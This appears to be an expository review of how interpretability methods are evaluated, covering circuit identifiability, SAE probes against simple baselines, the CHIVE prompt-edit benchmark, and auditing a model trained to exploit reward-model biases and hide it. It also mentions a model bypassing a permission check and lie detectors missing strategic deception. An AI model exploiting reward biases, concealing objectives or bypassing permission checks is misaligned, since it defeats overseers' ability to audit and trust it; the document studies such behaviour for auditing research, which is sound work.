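| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

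With signals from other prompts, the score was usually right, and its mistakes lowered agreement by only one to four percentage points on average. Given 100 test prompts, many of the pairs it got wrong were probably near-ties. With zeros, the score did slightly worse than chance on the range of years, and its mistakes lowered agreement by 26 points on average.

The team also used ten small models built with known mechanisms. For one of them, they compared the known mechanism with altered circuits of the same size. When the replacement values were zeros, the worse-behaved circuit scored higher in 72% of the comparisons, by an average of 61 points. When they were signals from other prompts, it scored higher in 1%. Among circuits that four automated methods found in the pretrained models, the worse one scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, even with signals from other prompts.

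Geng and colleagues attribute much of this to the replacements, which change the inputs that the remaining components receive. A circuit can then score well because it works on unusual inputs, even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong choices. The team had selected those cases, so the result shows that altered inputs can cause such mistakes, but not how often they do. The measure also tests only whether a circuit gives the right answers, so two circuits with different mechanisms can both score 100%.

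### One true algorithm or a useful summary

Realists about mechanisms can accept all these results and still hold that a network implements one particular algorithm. On their view, several explanations pass only because the tests so far are limited. The A-or-B example supports them, since a few more interventions ruled out all but one circuit. *Dead Salmons* replies that realists have more reason than anyone to care about identifiability, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm unless the evidence rules out the alternatives.

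Some evidence suggests that internal measurements can distinguish algorithms that behave alike. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms, four that sort and two that count, for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, and compared the models' activations. Their measure is close to 1 when two groups of models can't be distinguished by their activations, and close to 0 when they can. It was high for models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting.

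So the activations distinguish models that use different algorithms among these six, even though the models' answers barely differ. But the method doesn't identify which algorithm a model uses, and these six were known to be different from the start. Sun and Toneva also found that GPT-2 models resembled one another on the name task much more than they resembled Pythia models, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But models in a family also share much of their design and training data, which could produce the same pattern.

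Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the model, so they can accept more than one. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They also report that the developers of the search method used by Makelov and colleagues defended it on pragmatic grounds. A direction that works through a dormant route still lets people predict and change what the model does.

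How good that defence is depends on how the explanation will be used. {A} predicts the A-or-B network's output perfectly and is simpler than the true explanation. But a safety team that removed A to disable a dangerous behaviour would find the behaviour unchanged, because B would still produce it. To avoid that mistake, a pragmatist has to run the same interventions as a realist.

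## Simple methods as baselines

Anyone who values an explanation for its usefulness should also check whether an easier method is just as useful. The researcher's probe classified 86% of new messages correctly, compared with 78% for a probe on a random network. Suppose she now gives the same messages to another language model and asks whether each writer is upset. This reader is right 91% of the time, and adding the probe's scores to its prompt makes no difference. People might call either comparison "beating the baseline", but they measure different things:

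$$\text{probe} - \text{probe on a random network} = 86 - 78 = 8 \text{ points},$$

$$\text{reader with probe} - \text{reader alone} = 91 - 91 = 0 \text{ points}.$$

The first difference shows whether there is any effect of the claimed kind, in this case whether training gave the model information about moods. The second shows whether looking inside the model adds anything to a simple method, such as prompting or reading the transcript. A probe can also beat a simple method on a network that has learned nothing. For example, if a list of emotional keywords classified 70% of messages correctly, the probe on the random network would beat it.

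If she claims only that the model represents moods, the reader's 91% is irrelevant, because it is evidence about the users and not about the activations. If she recommends the probe for detecting upset users, she needs the second comparison. She should then also compare how much compute each method takes, since a probe that reuses activations the model has already computed may be worth having just because it needs little extra compute.

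A complex internal method should also be compared with a simpler internal method. For an SAE, the simpler method is usually a linear probe on the same activations. If the SAE beats a dictionary of frozen random directions, that shows that training it helped, but not that the task requires an SAE.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging grammar. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They built each SAE probe by training a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, trained on the raw activations.

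The researchers had good reason to expect the SAE to help. If its features correspond to real concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should need less data and be less affected by misleading data. They therefore tested four difficult conditions as well as the ordinary one.

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Slightly worse |
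| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No meaningful improvement |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered test texts | Often worse |

One feature illustrates the failure on shifted data. It detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the team translated the test texts into French, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase.

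The SAE probes also exposed faults in two datasets, but the team found that ordinary logistic regression exposed the same faults. In one dataset, AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. The other, a well-known dataset, labels some ungrammatical sentences as correct. The SAE feature for grammar was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. But the two were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall, so the feature must have been less accurate on the other sentences.

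### What makes the comparison fair

Kantamneni and colleagues gave each method the same training examples and tried ten settings for each classifier. For most conditions, they used validation data to pick the best method for each task twice, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus SAE probes. They then compared the two picks on held-out test data. Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have repeated the error of reporting the best of 20 layers. In the conditions with wrong labels or shifted data, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

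The procedure had two small flaws. The team used test scores when deciding which SAEs to include, which slightly favoured the SAEs. Adding several SAE probes also gave the selection more chances to pick an overfitted one, which put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Neither flaw explains the result, because the best baseline also did better on average in a direct comparison with the best SAE probe.

Equal tuning is harder, because researchers spend more effort on the method they are proposing. An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. The SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text, and the baseline used the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations. Taking the maximum makes sense for features but works poorly for raw coordinates, which have no special meaning.

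Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much the comparison between SAE probes and a baseline depends on which tokens each can use. When both used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token but the baseline still used only the last, that share rose to 19.6%. The team then added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and allowed each method to use either its one-token or all-token version. The SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent wins had come from improving only the SAE probes.

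The study doesn't show that SAE features are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give probes only a mild advantage. They also mention work with scarce labelled data in which removing SAE features was better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions.

### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

Besides classification, internal methods can be used to explain why a model did something odd. A good explanation should help people predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an automated pipeline called CHIVE, which finds unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edits the prompts to look for the cause.

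In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

The prediction task uses the results of thousands of such edits. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and a description of one edit, then estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the team used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. The edits with little effect were also plausible, because the investigating agent had selected them as worth testing.

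Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of an activation, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second network can reconstruct that activation.
- An SAE lists the most active features at chosen tokens, with their labels.

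The table gives the AUC on 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly hurt Gemini. Predictors with tools also had more computation and more text to work with. If they had performed better, the team would have needed to check whether the extra computation alone explained the improvement.

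Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to make the tools succeed. They varied the number of calls and tokens per call, but Opus's AUC stayed between 0.012 below and 0.004 above its value with the transcript alone. They rewrote the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 optimise prompts and settings overnight. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens. A second target model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result.

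The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. The NLA descriptions given to the predictor stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. These clues alone predicted the outcome better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60. The transcript alone gave 0.77 on the same edits, and adding the clues raised that by only 0.001, since they mostly repeated what the predictor could already read.

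The tools did affect the predictor's verdicts. The NLA changed them on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, usually towards "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the first group and rose from 74% to 81% on the second, and these changes roughly cancelled out. In one case where the NLA misled the predictor, Gemma had copied the streaming channel name "xqc" from a default value in an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

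The team applied a similar baseline to models that predict their own behaviour. Training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the results of prompt edits made them much better at these predictions. But each model predicted the other's behaviour just as well after training on the other's data, so the improvement is no evidence that either model consults its own internal state.

CHIVE tests only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment. All the causes are visible in the prompt, which makes the test as favorable as possible to a reader of the transcript.

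### Finding a hidden objective

An internal method can help more when the transcript does not contain the cause of the model's behavior. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The model's training texts included invented research on 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was toward recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

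An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the root cause of a model's behavior, which was that the model was knowingly exploiting reward-model biases. The team kept the agent the same and varied its tools. Agents that could only talk to the model and use an NLA could find the cause. With earlier tools, the team had not reliably seen this unless the agent had training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read NLA descriptions calling this a known reward-model bias. The NLA's training texts did not contain the invented research. An SAE trained on general text revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea of reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help in any set-up.

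This is good evidence that an NLA can add something to conversation alone. NLAs also helped agents that could search all of the training data, but that result is weaker. Agents that could search only the pretraining texts, which contained the invented research, did better than agents that could search everything, and the NLA gave them no benefit. An agent with all the data could have searched those same texts first, so the NLA outperformed a simple method that could have been used better.

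The choice of layer also favoured the NLA. The team trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs at a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor who did not know the objective would have to search the layers, so a fair test would include that search. Karvonen and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind tends to leave conspicuous traces in the activations, while naturally occurring behaviour may not.

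Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recommend NLAs for suggesting hypotheses. In one of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's descriptions led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Karvonen and colleagues later described this behaviour and three others from the paper to two older Claude models, without giving them any activations. In at least 60% of attempts at each case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses. The hard part is often telling which guess is right, which CHIVE tests.

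### Proxy tasks, and whether useful explanations are true

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind want the field to make such comparisons routine. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they recommend judging methods on proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for a goal that nobody can test yet. Examples include extracting a hidden objective trained into a model and predicting which prompt changes will stop a behaviour, as in CHIVE. They advise starting with prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only if these fail.

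Their argument draws on their experience with SAEs. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but could not say what a given reconstruction error meant for understanding a model. They learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks such as classifying unfamiliar data, where the results were mostly disappointing. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and they mention a study in which SAEs made better detectors of personal information, except on English-only data.

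They accept that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that only detects the explicit thought "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They also require a new method to beat simpler ones, whereas a claim to understand something mainly has to make correct, nontrivial predictions.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that full understanding remains worth pursuing. It matters most when outward behaviour can't separate the hypotheses, for example when a model may be scheming. People who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Gao would measure progress by how faithfully an explanation reproduces the model's computation, and says that every current method scores zero on the strictest such measures. These measures also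 need care, because several circuits can pass the same test. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that judging internal methods against outside ones selects for work that does well in that comparison rather than work that produces understanding.

Gao's side is right that failing to beat a simple method is weak evidence against an explanation. Suppose accurate NLA descriptions have a 60% chance of failing to improve predictions in CHIVE, because the transcript already contains most of what matters, and inaccurate ones have a 95% chance. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.63 and lowers the probability that the descriptions are accurate from 50% to only 39%. A useful explanation can still be false, as the illusory direction in GPT-2 showed. But when an explanation correctly predicts the results of new interventions that its rivals get wrong, that is evidence that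 it is true as well as useful, so the better proxy tasks are useful to both sides.

The comparison matters because Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, often where nobody can check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a finding that a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it seen doing so as illegitimate, and reading activations gives limited evidence about that. The researchers recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive. Most of the case studies in the system cards also don't compare the tools with someone who reads only the transcript, so it is generally unclear how much the tools added.
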